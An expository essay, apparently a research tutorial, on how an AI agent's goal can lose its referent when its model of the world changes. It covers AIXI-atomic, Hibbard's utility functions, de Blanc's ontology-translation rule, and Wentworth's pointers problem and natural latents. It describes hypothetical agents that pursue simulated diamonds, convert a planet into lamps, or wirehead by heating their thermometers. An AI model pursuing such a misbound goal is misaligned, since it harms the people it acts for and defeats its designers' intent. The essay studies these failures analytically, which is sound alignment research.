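If every hypothesis describes the world in the same known format, designers can write one rule for counting diamonds and apply it to all of them, without searching for diamonds on an arbitrary work tape. But they have to choose the format before the agent has learned anything, and the agent has to use that format to explain everything it later sees.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

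In Arbital's version of this repair, the programmers know about atoms but haven't yet discovered nuclei. They require every hypothesis to be a simulated universe that represents each atom by a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. Carbon is 6, so a carbon atom inside a diamond is a 6 followed by a list of exactly four other 6s. A short program can count these in any universe that uses the format.

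Even this count measures diamond imperfectly. A molecule of neopentane gas adds 1 to the count, because one of its five carbon atoms is bound to the other four. But an agent with a limited supply of carbon would still prefer diamond, in which nearly every atom is counted.

The resulting agent, called AIXI-atomic, is a variant of AIXItl that considers only universes of this kind. The tutorial *ontology identification* lets them contain up to 10<sup>100</sup> particles spread over up to 10<sup>50</sup> light years. Two problems have to be set aside before the agent can work at all:

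- The classical physics of 1900 gets some ordinary phenomena wrong. It implies, for example, that a hot oven gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Arbital therefore supposes that the simulation rules include whatever corrections they need to reproduce everything the programmers have observed.
- A list of atoms doesn't indicate where the agent is or what it sees. Arbital supposes that each universe contains exactly one hypercomputer, an impenetrable machine that runs the agent. The programmers also supply a bridge rule, which turns the simulated light hitting the agent's webcam into webcam data. Finding such a rule is a problem of its own.

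Write *w* for a simulated universe, *B* for the bridge rule, and *D* for the number of carbon atoms bound to four others, added up over the agent's lifetime. In the notation of Mennen's equation, AIXI-atomic chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{w\,:\,B(w,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}D(w,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(w)}$$

The last sum now runs over atomic universes instead of all programs, and the program utility is a count that any programmer could code. Otherwise the agent learns and plans as AIXI does.

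If the world consisted of classical atoms, AIXI-atomic would have the goal about physical states that its designers intended, and that goal would cover even the diamonds in the sealed vault.

### What the agent does in a quantum world

Real diamonds consist of nuclei and electrons that obey quantum mechanics, and none of AIXI-atomic's universes contains such particles. Experiments on radioactivity, for instance, would eliminate the universes that look most like ours, leaving only those that produce the right webcam data in some other way. According to Arbital, the simplest of these will be an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

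Such an extravagant hypothesis can outweigh a simpler-looking one because its weight depends on the length of its description, not on the size of the thing described. Suppose the computer and its program take a million bits to describe, while a universe without the computer needs an extra 100-bit rule for every surprising experiment. After 10,000 such experiments, the two descriptions are equally long. After ten more, the description with the extra rules is 1,000 bits longer, so that hypothesis has only 2<sup>−1,000</sup> times the weight of the computer hypothesis.

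In the agent's model, the diamonds its designers want are now data in the computer's memory. If that memory is made of silicon, a simulated diamond contains no carbon and scores 0. The agent therefore does not value what people would call real diamonds, and it looks for ways to make diamond in the universe outside the computer.

Arbital says it is unclear what the agent would do, since this depends on the details of a universe that doesn't exist. Suppose the imagined computer stores each 1 in its memory by moving a carbon atom into a diamond crystal. The agent would then prefer actions that made the simulation store more 1s. People in the laboratory would see it rearranging matter for no apparent reason.

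Programmers today could write the simulation rules in terms of quantum fields and avoid this particular failure. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. Arbital recommends a design that doesn't depend on knowing the final physics or, failing that, a prominent warning that the design depends on it.

### Zero probability and constant utility

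Another remedy is to let the agent consider every kind of physics and have the counting rule return 0 wherever it finds no carbon atoms. The agent could then believe in quantum mechanics directly, without imagining a giant computer. *Ontology identification* explains that the agent would still behave the same way.

To see why, divide the hypotheses that still fit the history into atomic worlds, *A*, and all others, *N*. Let *P*(*w*) be the relative weight of a world, *p* the total relative weight of the atomic worlds, and *c* the constant utility of the others. The expected utility of a policy π is

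$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] &= \sum_{w\in A}P(w)\,D(w,\pi)+\sum_{w\in N}P(w)\,c\\ &= p\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[D\mid A]+(1-p)\,c\end{aligned}$$

Neither *p* nor *c* depends on the policy, so as long as *p* is greater than zero, the best policy is the one that leads to the most expected diamond in the atomic worlds. An agent that gave all other worlds zero probability would maximise the same quantity. The constant *c* could also differ between non-atomic worlds, provided the agent's actions didn't affect it.

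For example, suppose quantum worlds have a relative weight of 0.999999, and the remaining 0.000001 belongs to an atomic world that contains a simulating computer. The agent can build a factory that would make a million diamonds in the quantum worlds but none outside the computer. Or it can flash a lamp in a pattern that, through some quirk of the computer, would produce a single diamond outside it.

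| Hypotheses and utility | Value of the factory | Value of the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic worlds only | 0 | 1 |
| All worlds, with 0 for non-atomic ones | 0 | 0.000001 |
| All worlds, with 5 for non-atomic ones | 4.999995 | 4.999996 |

All three agents flash the lamp. The last two are almost certain that they live in a quantum world, but this doesn't affect their choice, because nothing they do there changes their score.

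AIXI-atomic can therefore be described as an agent that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms with no parts. Its designers defined this goal precisely, but real carbon atoms have parts, so no such diamonds exist.

The agent would still be dangerous after it discovered this. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* mentions that an agent might lose all ability to understand the world and so pose no threat, but AIXI-atomic still predicts its percepts well. Reducing *p* from one half to one in a trillion shrinks the differences between policies but does not change their ranking, so the agent would convert a whole planet into lamps if this slightly increased the expected amount of diamond in the atomic worlds.

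### Whether AIXI-atomic has an ontological crisis

A commenter on LessWrong objected that an agent whose prior and utility function share one ontology can never abandon it. If its prior is expressive enough, the agent will model new observations in the old terms; otherwise, it will become increasingly confused. In both cases its utility function still applies unchanged, unlike that of de Blanc's temperature controller, which replaces one ontology with another.

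AIXI-atomic illustrates the expressive case, since it models quantum physics as the output of a computer made of atoms. It would illustrate the confused case if its programmers allowed only a million particles per universe, too few to build that computer. Eventually every allowed universe would contradict the webcam data, and every plan would score 0. If the programmers also allowed for random noise in the webcam, some universes would remain consistent with the data, and the agent would treat each quantum effect as noise.

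The commenter is right that AIXI-atomic has no ontological crisis, because it never gives up its ontology and can always compare the outcomes of its actions. But the commenter also conceded that a utility function written by human designers might no longer correspond to reality as they intended, which is the problem described on Arbital. The remaining disagreement is only over whether to call this a crisis.

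A programmer could easily detect that the utility function of de Blanc's controller had lost its input, but AIXI-atomic would keep calculating without an error, so nothing inside it would show that its goal no longer corresponded to the world. The commenter also doubted that an agent would stop acting because its values had become very hard to influence. More likely, it would pursue unlikely worlds in which it had more influence, or gather resources to find out whether it had any.

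*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis, quotes de Blanc's view that "an agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful agent". That isn't true of AIXI-atomic's predictions, because unlimited computing power lets it simulate a computer that simulates everything else. A real machine wouldn't have enough computing power to do this, so it would have to replace its ontology.

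People can control the ontology of less ambitious systems. Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that the problem had not yet arisen in practice, because programmers either designed an agent's model or controlled how it changed. *Ontology identification* similarly lists a possible special case in which an AI never modifies itself and stores its knowledge in a format its programmers know. Arbital adds that programmers might cope with changes to the model if they could read the changes quickly enough, or if routine changes left some levels of the model intact. All these methods depend on people understanding the model, which becomes harder as the agent learns more.

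### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard (2012) proposes fixing less in advance. His agent learns its own model of the world, and the designers supply only a description of what to look for in that model. He bases the idea on his own motives. For example, he wants his dogs to be happy, so he is pleased when he believes they are resting in the kitchen, even though he can't see them. He judges their happiness by his model of the world, not by anything he currently perceives. Watching a film changes his beliefs about a make-believe world but not his beliefs about the dogs.

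The agent's model is a single program that may involve chance, such as a dynamic Bayesian network. A network of this kind consists of variables and of rules that give the probability of each variable's next value, depending on the values of others. To choose its model, the agent scores every program *q* by its prior weight and by how probable it makes the history *h*, and keeps the winner:

$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q}\; 2^{-\ell(q)}\,P(h\mid q)$$

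The winning program may have hidden variables whose values the agent can't observe. Let *z* be one possible course of these hidden values. The agent gives each *z* a utility and averages according to how probable the model makes it:

$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z\mid h,\lambda(h))\;u_{\lambda(h)}(h,z)$$

For instance, a hidden variable might represent whether a box contains a diamond, and the goal might assign a utility of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 that the box contains a diamond, the expected utility is 0.7. The agent can raise this number by putting a diamond in the box.

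Keeping only the winning program makes the agent easier to analyse, but the agent then ignores the other candidate programs. Suppose two programs predict the same percepts and one is one bit longer, so their relative weights are 2/3 for the shorter and 1/3 for the longer. Pressing a button adds one diamond to a vault in the shorter program's world but destroys three in the longer program's world. The weighted average change per press is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3 diamonds, so Mennen's agent would not press the button. Hibbard's agent would press it because it uses only the shorter program.

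Which program scores highest can also change suddenly. Suppose a 10-bit program gives each observation a probability of 1/2, while a 20-bit program gives each a probability of 3/4. The shorter program scores higher until the 18th observation, when the longer one overtakes it. The agent then drops the old program along with all its variables, including any that its utility function referred to. Hibbard's agent can therefore have the ontological crisis that AIXI-atomic avoids. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), notes that the utility function has to depend on the entire history because the model does.

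How designers write the utility function depends on what they know about the world at the start. Hibbard distinguishes three cases:

| Knowledge at the start | What designers can do |
|---|---|
| Everything, as in chess | Program the model and the utility function directly |
| Something, as in the physical world | Write specifications for the agent to match to structures in its learned model |
| Nothing | They cannot define a model-based utility function |

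In the physical world, a specification could be almost any kind of information. For example, designers might identify a person by name and address, a physical description, and photographs and recordings. At first the agent would pursue a separate training goal that rewards learning about the world. It would switch to its real goal once its model predicted well enough, and might occasionally return to training.

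Hibbard acknowledges that these specifications are assumptions about the world, so his method can't work in every environment. If nothing in the model matches a specification, the agent fails or keeps searching. A false match is more dangerous because the agent wouldn't detect it. The proposal needs a procedure that reliably finds the intended structure in a model nobody has seen, and Hibbard doesn't provide one for things like people or diamonds. He expects the approach to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world, but his evidence is two small examples.

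### Languages that expose causes and categories

Matching would be easier if designers knew more about the form of the model. Arbital suggests a "transparent prior", which allows only hypotheses written in a language that designers can interpret and that can express any computable prediction. The language would specify only how a hypothesis has to describe the world's contents, and not, as AIXI-atomic's format does, what those contents are.

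Arbital's simplest example is the dynamic Bayesian network. Unlike an arbitrary program, a network represents causes explicitly, so a goal could refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond". Arbital also describes a hypothetical, richer language of objects, causal relations and categories of similar things. The hope is that the simplest successful description of the world in this language would already include diamond as a category, perhaps as number 803,844 on a list that designers would know how to read.

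However, any language that can describe every computable world can also describe a computer, so a hypothesis can describe the world indirectly, as a program running on that computer. Arbital describes this risk for Bayesian networks, where the only natural description of the environment might be a simulation of some other program that simulates the environment. This would be the same failure as AIXI-atomic's.

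Description lengths determine whether this happens. Suppose the real world takes 5,000 bits to describe in some opaque programming language, and a computer that runs that language takes 1,000 bits to describe in the transparent one. The agent can then describe the world in 6,000 bits by hiding it in the computer. If a direct description in the transparent language takes 5,500 bits, it has 2<sup>500</sup> times the weight of the hidden one, and designers can read the agent's main hypothesis. If it takes 6,500 bits, the hidden description outweighs the direct one by the same factor. AIXI-atomic has no direct description of a quantum world at all, so it would rely on the hidden one. A transparent prior therefore needs a language in which the direct description of our world is shorter than the hidden one. Nobody has produced such a language, and it would be hard to prove that a candidate qualified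 without already knowing the world's physics.

Designers with a suitable language would still have to identify diamond in it. They could do this by describing its structure, telling the agent to look for things made of six particles of one kind, six of another and six of a third, and bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. If the description is good enough, the agent can repeat the search whenever its model changes. But designers can write the description only if they can guess how the language would represent an atom.

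The other approach is to give the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as their cause. *Ontology identification* points out that a picture has many causes, including the light that entered the camera, the stone, the geological pressure that formed the stone, and the laws of physics. More examples could exclude some of these causes. Pictures of laboratory-grown diamonds would rule out geological pressure, and pictures taken under different lamps would rule out any particular kind of light. It is an open question which examples would pick out diamonds and no other sparkling white things, especially once a powerful agent searches for the easiest thing that fits.

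Goals about causes also have a weakness that Arbital calls "Christiano's hack". An agent advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences might conclude that they are running many simulations of agents with exactly its percepts. The most probable cause of its diamond pictures would then be a computer belonging to one of them. By choosing what to simulate, the superintelligences could change what the agent's goal refers to. AIXI-atomic imagines an outside computer because its language can't express a better explanation, but this agent could infer one by reasoning correctly in an adequate language.

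Arbital proposes a toy problem as a first test of these ideas. An agent would learn a simple Bayesian network, a separate program would find the object of the agent's goal in the network, and the agent would pursue that object even though the object was several causal steps from anything the agent could observe. Hibbard's agent with three on/off variables comes close to this, since it learns a small model and pursues a hidden variable. A harder version of the problem would give the agent new information that changed the structure of its model, and require it to keep pursuing the same thing.

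## Translating a goal from an old ontology to a new one

Unlike AIXI-atomic, a real machine would have to replace its ontology as it learned, and each time its goal would have to be rebound to the new ontology. De Blanc's 2011 paper gives a rule for doing this automatically. Designers write a utility function for one model that they understand, and the rule converts it into a utility function for another. De Blanc explains the method with one old model and one new one, but he expected a practical agent to consider many models at once, with its goal translated into all of them before the agent was switched on.

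### A map between two models

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. In each time step, the model receives the agent's action, moves to a state, and outputs a symbol that the agent perceives. A transition matrix *T*<sup>x</sup> for each action *x* and a single output matrix *A* describe the model completely. Column *j* of *T*<sup>x</sup> lists the probabilities of the next state if the current state is *j*, and column *j* of *A* lists the probabilities of the symbols that the agent might perceive in state *j*. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

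The translation is a matrix φ with a column for each new state and a row for each old state. Column *j* spreads a total probability of 1 over the old states that new state *j* might correspond to. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of those old states:

$$U_1(j)=\sum_i U_0(i)\,\varphi_{ij}$$

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, regardless of how their states are labeled. φ should match the models state for state if they have the same structure, and come close to doing so if their structures are almost the same. He considers the second case the relevant one, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

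To measure the resemblance he adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. He writes it φ<sup>−1</sup>, though it need not be a true inverse. The two maps together allow a detour. To predict what an action does in the new model, translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. A good pair of maps makes the detour agree with the direct prediction, in both directions, and also makes the two models agree about what the agent perceives:

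$$\psi T_0^x\varphi\approx T_1^x,\qquad \varphi T_1^x\psi\approx T_0^x,\qquad A_0\varphi\approx A_1,\qquad A_1\psi\approx A_0$$

De Blanc scores each approximation by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q* it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With logarithms to base 2, an approximation that gives a probability of 1/2 to something certain costs 1 bit, and one that gives it a probability of 0 costs infinitely many. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

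$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\|A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\|A_1\psi)$$

This version follows de Blanc's explanation in words. His printed formula has ψ*A*<sub>0</sub>φ where it should have *A*<sub>0</sub>φ, and φ*A*<sub>1</sub>ψ where it should have *A*<sub>1</sub>ψ. The printed products are generally undefined, because the output matrix already turns states into symbols and a map between states can't take symbols as input.

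### The corridor

De Blanc tests the rule on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other locations have 0. The old model leaves nothing to chance, so every column of its matrices contains a single 1, and a table can replace them:

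| Old location | After moving left | After moving right | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | Second | Left end |
| Second | First | Third | Neither end |
| Third | Second | Fourth | Neither end |
| Fourth | Third | Fourth | Right end |

Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five locations. Common sense suggests it should still stand at the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stand one step short of the end, since the corridor turned out longer than expected.

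His program starts from random maps and improves them in small steps until no small step helps, a method called hill climbing. It stopped at several different solutions. In the best of ten runs, φ translated the new locations into old ones as follows:

| φ | New first | New second | New third | New fourth | New fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old second | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
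| Old third | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same run gave this ψ for the opposite direction:

| ψ | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New first | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New second | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New third | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends correspond to the ends, and the new middle location is about half the old second location and half the old third. Multiplying the old utilities by φ gives

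$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\varphi=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so the agent goes on to stand at the right end of the longer corridor.

The outputs alone explain this result. If φ matched the new fourth location with the old right end, the old model would predict that the agent sees the right end there. The new model assigns probability 1 to the agent seeing neither end, so the divergence would be infinite. The goal was therefore easy to translate. The agent can see when it is at the right end, so its designers could have written the same goal in terms of percepts, and it would not have needed translating when the ontology changed.

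The goal of standing in the old third location is harder to translate, because the agent can't see the difference between that location and the second. The utilities of the four old locations are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and φ turns them into 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0 for the five new ones. The agent would head for the new fourth location, next to the right end. This is a sensible translation if "third" meant "one step from the right end", but not if it meant "two steps from the left end", which would be the new middle location.

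### How much survives the round trip

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. Starting from the old model, the product of the two matrices is

$$\varphi\psi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.014&0.001&0\\0&0.851&0.142&0\\0&0.134&0.855&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The paper has 0.137 at the top of the third column, which must be a mistake for 0.001, since the column's probabilities add up to about 1.14 with the printed value. With the corrected entry, an agent that starts in any of the four old locations returns to it with a probability of at least 0.85.

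Mapping from the new model to the old one and back loses more information. An agent in the new model's middle location returns to it with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to end up in the location to its left (0.360) or to its right (0.355). In the new model, an agent that moves right from the middle always reaches the fourth location. When the prediction is made through the old model, that outcome has a probability of only 0.36, and the agent ends up at the right end with a probability of 0.50. Some loss is unavoidable however good the search is, because the old model has only four states to represent the new model's five.

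The loss affects a graded goal, but not a goal about the ends. Suppose the four old locations are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so that each step to the right is equally good. The translated utilities of the five new locations are about 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 1, so the steps at the ends are now worth twice as much as those in the middle. Equal steps would have given 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. The difference can change what an agent chooses. Given a choice between the second location for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the right end and a 70% chance of the left end, an agent with the translated utilities takes the certain option, while one with equal steps gambles. Both goals are arguably faithful to the original, since the first preserves the value of particular places and the second preserves the rule that all steps are equally good.

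### A limit from symmetry

De Blanc's rule compares states only by how they change and what the agent perceives in them. If two old states are alike in both respects, the rule treats them the same, even if one satisfies the goal better than the other.

Let *J* be a matrix that swaps some of the old states, and suppose the swap changes neither the effects of actions nor the outputs. In symbols, *JT*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> = *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>*J* for every action *x*, and *A*<sub>0</sub>*J* = *A*<sub>0</sub>. Now take any pair of maps φ and ψ and replace them with their mirror images, *J*φ and ψ*J*<sup>−1</sup>. The predictions for the new model stay the same:

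$$\psi J^{-1}T_0^xJ\varphi=\psi T_0^x\varphi,\qquad A_0J\varphi=A_0\varphi$$

The predictions for the old model change only in the order of their rows and columns. The same reordering does not change *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> or *A*<sub>0</sub>, so the rule compares the same pairs of columns as before, and their divergences have the same sum. The two pairs of maps therefore always get the same score, but they translate the goal into *U*<sub>0</sub>φ and *U*<sub>0</sub>*J*φ, which can differ.

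For example, suppose a diamond lies in one of two sealed drawers, and a lever moves it to the other. The agent never sees inside the drawers, and its goal is to have the diamond in the left one. It then adopts a better model of physics, in which the same situation has two states, X and Y. Matching X with "left" and Y with "right" gives a perfect score, and so does the opposite matching. Suppose the new model gives X a probability of 0.9.

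| Translation | Value of leaving the lever alone | Value of pulling it |
|---|---|---|
| X is "left" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| X is "right" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The random starting point of the search determines which of the first two goals the agent gets. Averaging the two goals removes this randomness but leaves the agent with no reason to prefer either drawer. If the new model gave X and Y equal probabilities, averaging would lose nothing, because the agent would be indifferent anyway.

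The corridor has no such symmetry, because its two ends look different and moving right takes the agent away from one and towards the other. A sensor in either drawer would also break the drawers' symmetry. As with the sealed vault, a goal about something that has no effect on percepts needs information from somewhere else. In the drawer example, the rule doesn't help even a designer who can read both models perfectly and knows which old state is which.

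### Doubts about the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he wants to open the discussion of ontological crises. The method works only for finite models and takes too long to compute for large ones. He leaves others to handle continuous models and models whose time steps have different lengths, and to find efficient ways to search larger and more structured ontologies.

He also questions how he set up the problem. An agent with two models is uncertain about which model is right and, within each, about which state the world is in. These could be one kind of uncertainty. The designers would then write a single large model and assign utilities to only some of its states, and the agent would have to generalise to the rest. The agent would no longer need to translate its goal, but someone would still have to specify how it should generalise.

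In a LessWrong discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader agreed that the problem is important but thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms seemed "doomed or at least highly premature". The reader wondered whether de Blanc meant the algorithm seriously or only as a teaching device.

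Another reader liked the idea of matching structures but asked why de Blanc measured the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions trade places. The asymmetry is useful because the divergence heavily penalises a translation that rules out something the model expects, which kept the corridor agent from stopping one step short. But a different measure could lead to a different φ, and thus a different goal, and de Blanc gives no reason to think that the best measure of prediction error is also the best guide to what the designers wanted.

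De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. People don't always find this easy. Arbital describes someone who learns that the world consists of atoms and wonders how love, free will or even people fit in. Human desires evolved along with particular mental representations, such as the one we use for other people. Picturing a mere arrangement of atoms doesn't trigger those desires, so someone who does this may conclude that nothing in the universe matters. Arbital compares this to a utility function that counts only diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

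### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Choosing between two translations of a graded goal is partly a choice about values. Arbital argues that an agent faces such choices whenever it discovers that something it valued has parts.

Once a diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, so a crystal of it has the structure of diamond. The old goal referred only to carbon, and its designers never had to decide whether carbon-14 counted. The agent may therefore know every physical fact about carbon-14 and still not know whether to make diamonds from it.

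Arbital compares translating a goal into a new ontology to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something people should care about a great deal. For most of history, people applied the category to whole human minds. Minds turn out to have parts, and chimpanzees have some of them. They can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Even if scientists agreed on all of this, whether chimpanzees qualify would depend on how someone chose to redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities.

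De Blanc's rule would make such decisions without anyone noticing. Every column of φ has to add up to 1, so every new state must be some mixture of old ones, with no entry for "none of these". In a chemist's model, carbon-14 behaves almost exactly like carbon, so φ would match it with carbon and count it in full. For the chimpanzee, the best match might be 0.6 "person" and 0.4 "animal". If a person's welfare had a utility of 1 and an animal's 0, the chimpanzee's would get 0.6. That number would measure how well each category predicts the chimpanzee's behaviour, which is a poor basis for deciding how much its welfare matters.

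Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from these judgements. One could ask how to rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope, or how an agent could at least keep valuing carbon-12 while it identified doubtful cases and asked its programmers about them. A rule for clear cases would be useful even if no formula could settle the others.

### The pointers problem

A goal can also be translated from one mind's ontology to another's. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the researcher John Wentworth considers an AI that wants to help a person whose goals refer to her model of the world. He represents her as an ideal reasoner who has a Cartesian boundary and maximises expected utility. Most variables in her model are latent, meaning that she infers their values instead of observing them. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables, because she receives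 only light and sound from them.

A person's values concern how things really are, not her estimates of them. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she may want him to be living happily somewhere, although she will never find out. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the things she values are defined only within her model of the world, which may be wrong. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and just believing that they are would not be enough. But if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI could do for her.

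If an AI pursues a person's values using her model of the world, it predicts badly wherever she is mistaken, but its own model may lack the variables that her values refer to. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables in her model, and saying what correspondence means.

Asking her what she wants doesn't solve this problem. An AI could show her pictures from possible worlds and have her rank them, but she would rank a world with a hidden genocide as highly as one without, and the AI might conclude that she only wants genocide kept hidden. It could describe its planned actions and have her rank those, but some actions wouldn't fit her model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted the model people had before modern science. Nor could the AI rely on watching her behaviour,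 because it couldn't learn from this how much she values the happiness of people whom none of her choices affect.

Because of the words "if any", this problem is broader than the one de Blanc's rule addresses. Suppose that in the old model a walking ghost makes the floorboards creak at night, and in the new one the boards creak as they cool. The creaking sounds the same in both, so φ would match the walking ghost with the cooling boards. An agent that wanted the ghost to keep walking would then make sure the boards kept creaking. A person would more likely conclude that there had never been a ghost. The sum of divergences might also be too low to warn the designers.

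Wentworth thinks some latent variables do correspond to things in the world. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern, because it would help anyone make predictions.

### Variables with a guaranteed counterpart

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn this idea into a theorem. They ask when we can be certain that a latent variable in one model has a counterpart in another, without knowing what the other model looks like. They phrase the question in terms of two agents, but also apply it to old and new scientific theories.

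Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two observable quantities that appear in both models, Λ<sub>0</sub> a latent variable in the old model, and Λ<sub>1</sub> the latent variable or variables in the new one. There are three conditions:

- Agreement: the two models assign the same probability to every pair of values of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>.
- Mediation: within each model, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent once the latent variable is known. The latent variable therefore explains everything that they have in common.
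- Redundancy: *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is enough to work out Λ<sub>0</sub>, and so is *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

A latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is called natural. If the old model's latent variable, Λ<sub>0</sub>, is natural and the other conditions hold, then it is a function of the new model's latent variables, Λ<sub>1</sub>. A utility function of Λ<sub>0</sub> is therefore also a utility function of Λ<sub>1</sub>.

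Each observable carries the information in Λ<sub>0</sub>, so that information is part of what the two have in common. In the new model, everything they have in common passes through Λ<sub>1</sub>, so Λ<sub>1</sub> must also contain the information in Λ<sub>0</sub>.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other variable satisfying mediation comes with this guarantee. The new model can use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as its latent variable, because once *X*<sub>1</sub> is known, it gives no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>. A variable with a counterpart in every permitted model must have one in this model, so *X*<sub>1</sub> must determine it. By the same argument, *X*<sub>2</sub> must determine it too.

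Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, in bits. If mediation in the new model fails by ε<sub>med</sub>, and each observable leaves at most ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about Λ<sub>0</sub>, then

$$H(\Lambda_0\mid\Lambda_1)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with the same coin. The result of the first batch is the old variable, and the bias is the new one. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε<sub>med</sub> is 0. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. That is about the uncertainty of an event with a 1.6% chance of happening.

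Almost all of the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. When a coin's bias is within about 0.03 of one half, knowing the bias barely helps predict which side won. A small average error can therefore hide cases in which the translation fails, and an agent that chooses its own circumstances might steer into those cases.

### Whether the guarantee covers temperature and the corridor

*Natural Latents* uses temperature as an example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature precisely from any small chunk, and chunks that are far enough apart are almost independent given the temperature. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent variable over the chunks. This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature controller, whose goal no longer applied once its model stopped using classical atoms.

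The observables used to translate the goal have to appear in both models, so they can't be the detailed states of classical atoms, which don't appear in a quantum model. The controller could instead take an hour of readings from each of two thermometers at opposite ends of the region. Either set of readings is enough to determine the temperature, and the remaining errors of the two instruments are independent. Classical and quantum physics make practically the same predictions about ordinary thermometers. So if the agent's quantum model explains why the two thermometers agree, the temperature must be recoverable from it, even if atoms don't appear in the model.

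However, the translation preserves only what the two thermometers' readings have in common. By the redundancy condition, either thermometer's readings determine this shared quantity, so a goal about it depends only on the agent's percepts. The shared quantity is the temperature of the region as long as nobody tampers with the thermometers. If the agent can warm both thermometers with a lamp, their readings still share a quantity, but it is no longer the region's temperature. The theorem therefore protects the goal against a change of physics but does not prevent wireheading.

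*X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> can be variables that the agent never observes directly. *Condensation & Relevance*, a LessWrong post on a related theory, says that the given variables need not be directly observable, and that two agents need to agree only that they exist. If *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> were the contents of two places that no sensor reaches, the latent variable could describe the hidden part of the world, and a goal about that latent variable could be a state goal. But the designers would then need to find out which parts of the new model represent those two places, which is the original problem again.

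The corridor only partly meets the conditions. Suppose the agent has a second camera, giving it two views of its location, and the old and new models agree on how probable each view is. Either view reveals whether the agent is at the left end, the right end or neither, and nothing else links the two views. "At the right end" therefore has a guaranteed counterpart in the five-location model, without hill climbing. The old third location has no guaranteed counterpart, because the cameras can't distinguish it from the second. De Blanc's rule still translates it, but only because the rule also compares the effects of moving.

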